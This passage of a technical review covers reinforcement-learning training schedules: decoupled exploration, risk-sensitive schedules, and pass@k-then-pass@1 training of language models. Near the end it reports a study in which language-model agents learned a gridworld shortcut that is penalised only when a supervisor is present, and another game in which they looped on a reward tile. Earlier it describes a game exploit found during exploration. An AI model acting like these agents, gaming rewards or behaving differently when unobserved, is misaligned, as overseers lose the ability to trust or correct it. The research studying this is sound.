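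Starting the new policy from random weights removes any habit that exists only in the explorer's weights, but how much this helps depends on what that policy learns from.

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that a new network can be trained to keep an old policy's behaviour. They first trained policies offline for between 250,000 and 2 million updates. All reached similar scores, but those that trained longer had fewer active units in their networks and improved less in later online training. To fix this, they trained a new network to copy the old policy's actions, keeping a random part of the new network frozen during the copying. With IQL, this raised the total score over 16 tasks from 826 to 1,119. The new network can learn more easily, but it starts with the old behaviour by design, so copying a novelty-seeking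 policy would presumably transfer the novelty-seeking as well.

Early data can also keep influencing an agent after a reset. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* that an agent that learns while it collects data has more chances to reuse its oldest experiences. By their formula, after a million steps, the agent has trained on an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as on one from step 500,000. They got better results by resetting the agent, gradually reducing the use of old data and adding new layers to the network. The final policy in the two-policy method avoids this particular imbalance because it starts training only after all the data have been collected.

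Changing the weights doesn't change which situations the data cover. If the explorer never reached a situation, the data contain no evidence about it, and a pessimistic algorithm gives the final policy no incentive to seek it out. The data also include any loophole the explorer found that earns task reward.

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) explore without training a policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, they run 128 copies of the game, each of which mostly repeats one random action for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, they replace it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring copy, breaking ties by the error from random network distillation. They train a policy only after this exploration, starting it near the end of the best recorded games and moving the starting point earlier as it improves.

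The exploring phase found a previously undocumented bug, even though it had no policy weights in which to store a habit. If the player jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can repeat this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan had to write a check that detected the room and the jump, and treat any copy that used the bug as dead. Otherwise the search would have stayed on the same level collecting rewards. The final policy would probably have learned to use the bug too, since they train it on the highest-scoring games.

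Some of their best final policies wait near the first room for the key to reappear instead of going to find others, which the researchers regard as a legitimate feature of the game. They also discard any test run with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to exclude another known exploit. This keeps the exploit out of the reported scores but doesn't remove it from a policy that has learned it.

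Training more often on successful steps could make such a problem worse. Suppose only 0.1% of steps earn a reward, but a designer draws half of the training examples from those steps. If most of the rewards come from a loophole, nearly half of the final policy's training examples will show the loophole.

Filtering can help if designers know what to look for. In the language-model version of the design, Punjwani and Goldblum pass on only the shortest correct answer to each problem, and leave out answers that are too long or repetitive. The student model still picked up some of the explorers' behaviour. Over four rounds, the variety of its reasoning strategies rose nearly to the explorers' level, while the variety of its wording fell. Its accuracy also depended on the weight of the explorers' bonus. Accuracy was highest at a weight of about 0.5 and lower at very large weights, although still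 above the original model's. The novelty bonus thus had measurable effects on another model through data alone. These were mostly effects the designers wanted, and the experiment didn't include a later novelty penalty.

### The cost of training twice

Training a second policy takes more computation but no extra time in the environment. With IQL, Sobol Mark and colleagues used 2 million updates for each final policy. Training a deployable policy at ten points during exploration would therefore take 20 million updates. Starting each policy from the previous one could reduce that number, but this worked worse in the ant maze. The extra computation may still be worthwhile for a physical robot, since computation is usually cheaper than collecting data.

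Training can take much more data when the second policy also has to practise. In Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan used ten exploration runs of 400 million frames each, 4 billion in total, as the basis for one final policy. Training that policy took another 15 to 20 billion frames. The average score was 196,312, against 8,152 for the original random network distillation agent. Their method also requires returning the environment to any saved moment, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot.

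Offline training also makes settings harder to choose, because the designer can't test each option in the environment. Sobol Mark and colleagues report that the final policy can be sensitive to these settings. In the Cal-QL version, they sometimes used a smaller network or stopped training early when they saw signs of overfitting, and on the hammer task they divided the rewards by 100 to keep training stable.

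### Other ways to divide the work

Some later designs keep both policies active. *KEA* (Yang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) trains one agent with a novelty bonus and another on task reward alone. The agents share their data and take turns acting. The task-only agent takes over when the current situation is very novel, because its choices stay more random until it finds a reward, which helps it reach places neither agent has seen. In a simple navigation task, the pair averaged 0.40, against 0.24 for a single agent with a bonus from random network distillation. With a stronger novelty bonus, the final scores were equal, but the pair learned faster. The design is meant to improve exploration rather than to provide a cleaner policy for deployment, but it does produce a policy that has never received a novelty bonus.

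*Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization* (2023) also pairs an optimistic policy with a pessimistic one, but connects them by resetting their parameters during training. Whether a habit could pass from one policy to the other would depend on which weights the reset replaces and where the new ones come from.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) challenges the idea of a fixed order. Its method prepares a pool of policies offline, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, and tests them on a new online task. On the same task, an optimistic policy did best in one comparison and a pessimistic one in another. The method therefore lets a controller choose a policy at every step to suit the current situation, and continues to train the chosen policy. This may suit a robot whose surroundings keep changing,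 but it leaves optimistic policies available for as long as the robot is adapting.

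## Moving from risk-seeking to risk-averse training

The schedules described so far change how an agent treats novelty. Others change how it treats risk, so that it favours gambles early in training and avoids them later. The two kinds of schedule sometimes have the same effect but can also have opposite effects.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

Most agents learn the average return of each action, where the return is the total reward that follows the action. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. It can then score an action by averaging only part of that distribution.

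Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, built a small environment that shows the difference this makes. Going left gives a reward of about 10, while going right gives either about 5 or about 13, with equal probability.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst quarter of returns | 10 | 5 |
| Average of all returns | 10 | 9 |
| Average of the best quarter of returns | 10 | 13 |

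A risk-seeking agent, which averages only the best quarter of returns, goes right. A risk-neutral agent, which averages all returns, goes left, as does a risk-averse agent, which averages only the worst quarter. The average over the worst share of returns is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If a designer gradually widens the share from the best quarter to all returns, the agent switches from right to left when the share reaches the best 80%.

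In a gridworld test in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), more risk-seeking agents had higher best-case returns but lower average returns. Pass@k training, the subject of the next section, makes a language model tolerate risk in a similar way.

### Known odds and unknown odds

As an agent gains experience, it becomes less uncertain about an action's average return, but the individual results remain just as random. A count-based novelty bonus for that action therefore shrinks by itself as the agent repeats it, while a preference for risk lasts until the designer changes it.

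Cho and colleagues explain that, in practice, a neural network's learned spread reflects both the randomness of the environment and the agent's lack of data, and that separating the two takes extra computation. A bonus for a wide spread, meant to encourage exploration, may therefore lead the agent to favour actions because their outcomes are random. An earlier method shrank the bonus over time to prevent this, but Cho and colleagues found that its exploration was still biased towards risk.

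Their own method draws a new random weighting of the returns at each step, sometimes favouring high returns and sometimes low ones, and steadily lowers the limit on how uneven the weighting can be. They prove that the agent's value estimates converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy if the limits add up to a finite total over endless training. A limit that shrinks as 1/t^1.001 meets this condition, while 1/t narrowly fails it.

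A risk schedule can thus act as a novelty schedule when the learned spread is wide mainly because data are scarce, and it can also be designed to do so. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) makes the agent more cautious in less familiar situations. It sets the agent's risk level from the error in random network distillation, the same signal that the Atari agents received as a bonus. If the rescaled error is u, the agent averages the worst fraction e^(−u) of returns. At u = 0 it is risk-neutral, and at u = 2 it considers only the worst 14%.

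Training can also combine risk aversion with novelty-seeking. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses optimism about the unknown to learn a risk-averse policy quickly. An agent that avoids known gambles may still seek out new things, so risk aversion at the end of training doesn't establish that the agent avoids novelty.

### A short risk-seeking phase in StarCraft

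Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents on eight combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Their schedule begins with the best quarter of returns and widens the window to the whole spread. For risk-averse teams, it then narrows the window to the worst quarter. They compared these teams with others that trained at the final risk level from the start. The table gives the final percentage of battles won in five of the scenarios:

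| Scenario | Neutral throughout | Seeking to neutral | Averse throughout | Seeking to averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 82.2% | 84.9% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| 3s vs 5z | 42.2% | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| corridor | 53.3% | 66.2% | 12.2% | 32.0% |
| MMM2 | 4.4% | 51.8% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% | 8.6% |

The schedule raised the win rate in seven of the eight scenarios for risk-averse teams and in six for risk-neutral teams. Teams that stayed risk-seeking failed in every scenario.

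The final risk level also mattered. Risk-averse teams attacked more, while risk-seeking teams moved around more. In "3s vs 5z", where a team has to alternate between attacking and retreating, risk-averse teams never won, with or without the schedule.

The risk-seeking phase was very short, as the schedules lasted 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 steps out of 8 million, or about 0.6% of training at most. In "3s5z", longer schedules led to lower win rates. Oh and colleagues attribute this to agents exploring when they should have been settling into stable learning, but they didn't test this explanation separately. They also didn't run the schedule in reverse, so the gains might come partly from experiencing several risk levels rather than from starting with the riskiest.

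A follow-up paper, *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), suggests why early optimism helps teams. In one simple game, the team earns the maximum reward of 8 only if every agent picks the first of three actions. Averaged over what teammates might do, the three actions are worth −56, −30 and −26 to each agent, so a cautious agent picks the third. An agent that considers only the best quarter of returns ignores most of the cases in which its teammates fail to cooperate. Risk-seeking teams found the maximum more often than teams exploring at random. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises this link between optimism and risk-seeking and also reports better coordination.

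The benefit doesn't carry over to every algorithm. *RiskQ* (2023) describes a different method for training teams, and adding a schedule from risk-seeking to risk-averse made that method slightly worse in two StarCraft scenarios. One was "MMM2", where Oh, Kim and Yun had seen their largest gains.

### Increasing pessimism in SHAPO

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, never make their agent optimistic, but they do vary how pessimistic it is. Their aim is to reduce accidents during training. The uncertainty in question concerns the policy's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each update has three steps:

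1. Find the change to the parameters that makes the policy perform worst, within a limit δ on how differently it may act.
2. Calculate which adjustment would most improve this worse policy.
3. Apply that adjustment to the real policy.

The effect is strongest for rare actions. Mani and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case where actions follow a normal distribution. With δ at 0.005, a bad result from an action three standard deviations from the mean pushes the policy away about 30% harder than in ordinary training, while an equally good result attracts it about 24% less. This is similar to a novelty penalty, but it depends on the action's result as well as its rarity.

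The limit δ also corresponds to a degree of pessimism. If n independent samples support the current policy, the worse policy in step 1 lies √(2nδ) standard deviations below the expected performance. A designer can keep δ fixed and let the pessimism grow with n, or fix the pessimism and let δ shrink. The table works out both options, using the value of δ that most often did best in their tests:

| Samples (n) | Percentile of performance considered, with δ fixed at 0.0001 | δ needed to stay at the 5th percentile |
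|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33rd | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 8th | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004th | 0.000014 |

With δ fixed, pessimism is low early in training and rises later. Mani and colleagues prefer this because strong pessimism at the start would suppress exploration. The change in step 1 stays the same size throughout, but it counts as more pessimistic later only because the agent should by then be more certain of its policy.

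The second option is hard to apply because nobody knows n. An agent's consecutive experiences closely resemble each other, so 10 million steps contain far fewer than 10 million independent samples. If the designer uses the raw step count as n, δ shrinks much faster than the real uncertainty. After 10 million steps, the 5th percentile requires a δ of about 0.00000014, about 70 times below the smallest value in the researchers' main search. They found that a very small δ makes the method behave like ordinary training, so the pessimism effectively disappears.

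In the comparison on a simulated navigation task, both options still beat the unmodified algorithm. The results support some pessimism, but they don't establish that increasing pessimism over time is better than reducing it. The method also helped little with HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has few disasters to avoid because its episodes don't end in a fall.

### When caution hides success

Starting out cautious can stop an agent from learning at all. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh et al., 2022) demonstrates this in a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is therefore 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose by taking the detour, so the short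 route has the better average. The long route still gives better results in the worst 5% of episodes.

A standard risk-averse algorithm runs 400 episodes at a time and learns only from the 20 worst. At one point, up to half of the episodes reached the target by the long route, but none were among the 20 worst, so the algorithm never learned from them. Soon the 20 worst were all episodes in which the agent avoided the guard but never reached the target. Because they all scored −32, they gave the algorithm no information about how to improve.

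Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is hard to escape. If the lowest-scoring 25% of episodes all have the same return, the probability of escaping it within a million training steps is below one in ten million.

Their first remedy is a schedule in which the algorithm begins by learning from all episodes and narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. By itself, this failed in a different way. The agent learned the short route while it was close to risk-neutral. When training became risk-averse again, the agent could learn to avoid the guard, but by then it had stopped trying the long route and had no examples of it to learn from.

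In this experiment, the early phase had a lasting effect because it narrowed what the agent later tried, not because it left the agent preferring risk. That phase was risk-neutral, so the experiment doesn't test a full reversal from risk-seeking to risk-averse training, but a risk-seeking phase could presumably narrow the agent's experience in the same way.

The schedule worked when the researchers also made guards more frequent and more expensive during training. This kept the short route unattractive while the algorithm was still learning from successful episodes:

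| Training method | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-averse throughout | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional, risk-averse throughout | −32 | −32 |
| Schedule with harder conditions | 2 | −7 |

The remedy requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder elsewhere. Early caution also does not always cause blindness. Markowitz (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found that moderate pessimism improved exploration and reduced unsafe behaviour in simulated safety tasks. The maze algorithm was much more pessimistic, discarding 95% of its episodes.

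### Mice that start cautious

Animals often move in the opposite direction, from caution to risk-taking. Akiti and colleagues (2022) placed an unfamiliar object in an arena that their mice already knew. All the mice approached cautiously at first, keeping their noses towards the object and their tails behind them. Many later became confident enough to expose their tails to it.

Shen's *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* fits a model to the behaviour of 26 of these mice. It classifies 12 as brave, because they switched to confident approaches and later made fewer of them, and 5 as intermediate, because they switched but kept up their visits. The remaining 9 were timid and never switched.

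In the model, a mouse weighs its curiosity about the object against the believed hazard, the probability that a predator will notice the mouse. Curiosity works like a novelty bonus. It falls while the mouse is at the object, faster during confident approaches, and recovers while the mouse is away. The believed hazard rises the longer the mouse stays. No predator ever came, so every visit was evidence of safety.

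The more firmly a mouse holds its initial belief, the more slowly that evidence changes its behaviour. Suppose two mice both start out believing that the hazard is 30% per visit, but the first holds this belief as if it had made 2 past observations and the second as if it had made 50. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 5% and the second's only to 25%. In Shen's model, brave mice start with flexible beliefs and expect a low hazard on long visits. Timid mice start with firmer beliefs and expect a higher hazard, so they make short visits, which teach them little about longer ones. Their curiosity fades before their fear does. The model predicts that even timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too early to test this.

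Timidity could also come from risk aversion, which the model represents with CVaR, and the data couldn't distinguish this from pessimistic initial beliefs. A version with no risk aversion and different initial beliefs fitted equally well, but one in which the mice differed only in risk aversion did not. The distinction would matter after long experience, because a pessimistic belief fades with repeated safe visits, whereas risk aversion remains.

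### When early mistakes can't be undone

The mice have a reason for their order that a StarCraft agent lacks, because a mouse that meets a predator may die, while the agent can lose a simulated battle and start another.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 tasks left and earns 0.6 on each with its usual method. A new method would earn 0.8, but learning to use it safely takes 20 tries, each with a 2% chance of destroying the robot. The robot has a 67% chance of surviving all 20, so its expected total is about 536, compared with 600 if it keeps its usual method. In a simulator that restarts after every accident, learning the new method would be worthwhile.

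It therefore makes sense to start with optimism when failures do little harm and with caution when they are permanent. An agent that explores without exception will eventually take a fatal action if one exists, a problem that also applies to the theoretical agent discussed later. But the timid mice and the maze both show that caution can keep an agent from gathering the evidence that would justify being less cautious. The brave mice avoided this by starting with approaches that were safer but taught them less. A designer can similarly start with slow movements, supervised trials or a simulator.

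Schubert and colleagues' agent also starts out cautious, because nearly everything is unfamiliar at first. In simulated walking tasks, it reduced failures by up to a factor of seven compared with agents at a fixed risk level. Unlike a schedule based only on training time, it can also become cautious again when conditions change. But the error that makes it cautious shrinks only in situations it visits. If the agent avoids a harmless situation because it is unfamiliar, the situation stays unfamiliar, and the agent may keep avoiding it, much as the timid mice did.

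## Language models trained for several attempts, then for one

A language model can answer the same question many times, so designers can train it to get every answer right or to get at least one of several right. The second approach, known as pass@k training, does not penalise wrong attempts as long as another attempt is right. Averaging only the best quarter of returns had a similar effect for the StarCraft teams. Two groups of researchers have trained models for several attempts first and then for a single attempt, and their results give some idea of how much variety remains after the switch.

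### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
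3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If one answer in eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

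This kind of training usually lowers policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. For each choice of word, entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all options, where p is an option's probability. Four equally likely words give an entropy of 1.39. If one word has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically and experimentally that words with a positive advantage are the main cause of the fall in entropy. A small example suggests why. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods are correct, but A appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per option and a step size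 of 1, one training step raises A to 38% and B to only 11%. Further steps widen the gap.

How fast entropy falls depends on the training settings. GRPO limits how much an update can gain from changing a word's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, entropy stopped collapsing, because the probabilities of rare words in correct answers could increase more.

### What a single attempt hides

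If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 40% chance of solving each question has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@8 of 98%. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage.

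Long training for a single attempt can slightly improve reliability but considerably reduce coverage. In one experiment in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Yue and colleagues found that trained models can score below their base models on pass@k when k is large.

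Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind EIPO, report an extreme case in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, using mazes written out as text. After ordinary pass@1 training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.9% of the mazes with one attempt and only 14.4% with several. The extra attempts added almost nothing because the model kept giving the same kind of answer. The same model after pass@k training solved 47.7% with one attempt and 65.0% with several.

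### Giving credit to failed attempts

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a way to train directly for pass@k. The model writes n answers, and each possible group of k answers scores 1 if it contains at least one correct answer. An answer's weight in training, whether or not it is correct, is the number of successful groups it belongs to divided by the total number of groups.

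With eight answers and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups. If only one answer is correct, it belongs to 35 groups, all of them successful, so its weight is 35/70 = 0.5. Each wrong answer also belongs to 35 groups, but only 15 of those contain the correct answer, so its weight is 15/70, or about 0.21. The weights for other values of k are:

| k | Possible groups | Weight of the correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
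|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, a correct answer has a weight of k/n. A wrong answer has the same weight multiplied by the probability that at least one of k − 1 answers drawn at random from the others is correct.

On average, only the differences between weights matter, so giving a wrong answer a weight of 0.21 does not teach the model to be wrong. In the example with k = 4, the average weight is 0.25, the correct answer is 0.25 above it, and each wrong answer is about 0.036 below. With k = 1, the correct answer is 0.109 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.016 below. The ratio is seven to one in both cases, so for this question k = 4 pushes the model in the same direction as k = 1, but 2.3 times as hard.

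The larger difference is in how much each question affects training. If four of the eight answers are correct, the gap between the weights of a correct and a wrong answer is 0.125 at k = 1 but only 0.014 at k = 4. With five or more correct answers, the gap at k = 4 is zero, because every group of four already contains a success. Pass@k training therefore concentrates on questions the model rarely gets right and stops training on those it often gets right. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) calls this "question-level reweighting" because it treats all answers to the same question alike, so a wrong answer gets no extra credit for being unusual.

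In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version of the formula, which credits an answer only for what it adds to the rest of its group. When rewards are 1 or 0, a wrong answer adds nothing, so the weights in the example become 0.5 and 0. The average effect on training is the same. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that these weights are never negative, which leaves avoidable noise in the updates. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduced the variance by an average of 77% in one model.

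Chen and colleagues tested whether simply rewarding wrong answers would have the same benefit. They gave 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers the reward for a correct one, and the model got worse as the percentage rose.

### Why several attempts favour variety

If a model can learn to answer every question correctly, doing so is the best policy for any number of attempts, k. Variety helps when the model has several attempts and can't tell which approach a question needs. Suppose 60% of puzzles need method A and 40% need method B, and the puzzles look identical. A model that always uses A solves 60%, however many attempts it gets. A model that picks a method at random each time solves 50% with one attempt but 94% with four. Training therefore favours the second model when k = 4 and the first when k = 1.

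Walder and Karkhanis give an example that resembles risk-seeking. A policy chooses numbers that vary randomly around a target it can adjust. The reward is the square of the number if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As k grows, the best target moves closer to 1. More of the numbers then exceed 1 and get no reward, but this matters little as long as one lands just below 1.

In both examples, the effect should disappear if training switches to k = 1 and continues long enough. The puzzle-solver should go back to always using A, and the number-chooser should move its target away from the edge. If some variety remains after a switch in practice, the second phase may simply have been too short to remove it.

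### Switching from eight attempts to one

Keeping k high throughout training can lower pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, at k = 1 and at k = 8, and compared the results on a set of competition maths problems. Pass@16 was higher with k = 8 than with k = 1 (48.4% against 42.6%), but pass@1 was lower (20.7% against 22.2%). *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how this can happen even though both objectives favour the same change on any single question. An update that helps with one question can hurt performance on another, and pass@k training gives more weight to hard questions.

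Walder and Karkhanis therefore trained a model with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and with k = 1 after that. The final model did no worse on pass@1 than one trained with k = 1 throughout, and it had a higher pass@k for every k above 1, so an effect of the first phase survived the switch. They tried only one switching point, so the result doesn't establish how long the second phase would have to last for the advantage to disappear.

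The extra variety matters most when the model has almost no early successes to learn from. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual pattern puzzles, Gemma 2 reached a pass@1 of only 2% after training at k = 1, but 27% after training at k = 8 without ever switching to k = 1. On these puzzles, training for several attempts did not reduce the model's success on a single attempt.

Chen and colleagues tested the same order of training on Enigmata, a collection of 36 types of logic puzzle. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba:

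| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k only | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

Pass@k training followed by pass@1 training helped the smaller model greatly, but the larger one gained only 1.6 percentage points over pass@1 training alone. The first phase seems to have helped the smaller model find a method that the larger one could find without it. On code-breaking puzzles, the smaller model solved 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both, while the larger model solved 95.8% after pass@1 training alone. Some of the gain may also come from the extra stage of training, although more pass@1 training had stopped helping in the mazes.

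Scores did not improve on every type of puzzle after the switch. On sequential puzzles, the smaller model's pass@1 fell from 14.1% to 10.6%, close to the 9.6% it reached with pass@1 training alone.

### How much of the variety survived

On the Enigmata puzzles, the second phase raised pass@k as well as pass@1, so it is hard to separate what it preserved from what it added. The maths results are more useful here. Chen and colleagues trained four models and averaged their scores over four sets of competition problems. The last column compares each model's pass@k with that of the same model after pass@1 training alone, and gives the share of the first phase's advantage that remained after the switch. This share is a rough estimate of persistence, calculated here from their averages:

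| Model | Pass@1 only | Pass@k only | Pass@k, then pass@1 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 10.9% | 15.4% | 14.0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.5% | 17.0% | 13.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 48.7% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 57.6% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 30% |

All four models kept only part of the advantage. In each family the smaller model kept more, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. The advantages were only 3 to 5 percentage points, so small errors in the scores could greatly change the share each model appears to have kept.

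Despite the loss of some coverage, the full sequence gave all four models a higher pass@1 than either kind of training alone. Chen and colleagues also repeated the whole sequence on the 1.5B model, which raised its pass@1 from 24.2% to 25.7% and its pass@k from 52.2% to 54.7%.

In both phases, the reward depends only on whether answers are correct. Neither phase compares an answer with anything the model has written before, so neither rewards or penalises novelty directly. A model could earn the full reward in the first phase by cycling through the same few familiar methods on every question. Diversity of answers persisted after the switch, but none of these tests showed that the models had acquired a preference for novelty. The second phase stopped rewarding the model for having a second approach but did not penalise diversity itself, which makes it closer to fading out a novelty bonus than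 to reversing one. Researchers have also given language models actual curiosity bonuses, which the next section covers.

### Entropy bonuses and prompts to explore

A more direct way to keep a model's choices varied is to add an entropy bonus. The training objective becomes the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, where α is a small number. Unlike a novelty bonus, this rewards the model for spreading probability across its choices, whether or not it has made them before.

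The weight α is hard to set. Chen and colleagues found that a weight of 0.005 could make the model collapse, while smaller weights did worse than pass@k training and performance declined as training went on. Walder and Karkhanis tried several weights for each model and task and reported only the best result. For Gemma 2 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, that result was a pass@1 of 4%, compared with 27% for pass@k training.

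Jin and colleagues had more success with a bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below a target, which they set to the model's entropy at the start of training. The bonus's weight rises while entropy is too low and falls otherwise. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near the target. Accuracy on a maths competition kept improving and overtook that of a model without the bonus, so a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

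Entropy can also guide training without being a goal. Chen and colleagues ranked questions by the entropy of the model's answers, then used pass@1 training for the half with the highest entropy and pass@k training for the rest. This worked better than using either method for all the questions. Unlike a fixed schedule, it lets some questions move on to pass@1 training before others.

More varied wording doesn't necessarily help a model find a different plan. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games for testing safety. In one game, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. A separate safety score, which the agent never sees, always deducts those points.

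Before training, the models had low reward and safety scores. Training raised the reward, but the safety score lagged behind because the models had learned to take the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25. In the two smallest models, the safety score stayed near zero.

Çağatan and Zhao then added a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions and to question whether the obvious move was the best one. The model explored more at first and took longer to settle on a policy, but after finding the shortcut it settled on the same unsafe one as before. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 made no difference in this game, and a weight of 0.1 made the model's output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that such bonuses vary individual words, while finding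 a safer route requires following a different plan for many steps.

They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, but that explanation fits another of their games, Boat Race, better. There, the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile and earned a reward of about 22, when completing laps could have earned about 50. More exploration could have revealed the better option. In the supervisor game, the shortcut earns more when nobody is watching, so the reward would still favour it even if a model had tried every path.

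The gridworld study did not penalise exploration later in training, so it doesn't test a reversal schedule. In contrast to the pass@k results, its period of greater exploration had no visible effect on the final policy.

### Why entropy is a poor measure of what a model learned

Comparing entropy before and after a change of training can mislead about whether variety survives. As Yu, Li and Wu (2026) explain in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, average entropy combines at least three things: variety among wrong answers, variety among correct methods, and different wordings of the same method.

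Suppose a model is right half the time, using two correct methods equally often, and spreads its failures evenly over four wrong answers. The entropy of its choice is 2.5 bits. After one kind of training, it is always right and still uses both methods equally. After another, it uses one correct method half the time and gives one wrong answer the other half. Entropy falls to 1 bit in both cases, even though the second model is no more accurate than before and has lost a correct method.

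Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and found that entropy did not predict which would perform best. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71% on a maths test, up from 36% before training. The models were also generally less certain of their wording when they were wrong. This held even when the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, so high average entropy may reflect mostly confusion.

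They also estimated how many distinct correct methods each model still used, counting a rarely used method as a fraction of one. If a model that used two methods equally often starts using one of them 90% of the time, its effective number of methods falls from 2 to about 1.4. By this measure, the trained models kept 84% to 99.9% of their original variety. Models that kept more methods tended to have a higher pass@64, but the comparison included only five or six models of each size. The experiments used one training run per algorithm, and another model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

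Jin and colleagues found that how entropy relates to performance also depends on the task. During maths training, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on one maths competition and −0.89 on a programming test. Entropy was a better guide to other properties. Models with lower entropy gave less varied answers and tended to be more overconfident, with a smaller gap between the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers.

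Under a reversal schedule, entropy could drop after the switch because the model has stopped favouring new approaches, makes fewer mistakes, or has settled on one way of phrasing things. Counting the different correct methods it uses removes some of this ambiguity, but doesn't measure whether it favours unfamiliar methods, since all the methods counted could be familiar to it.

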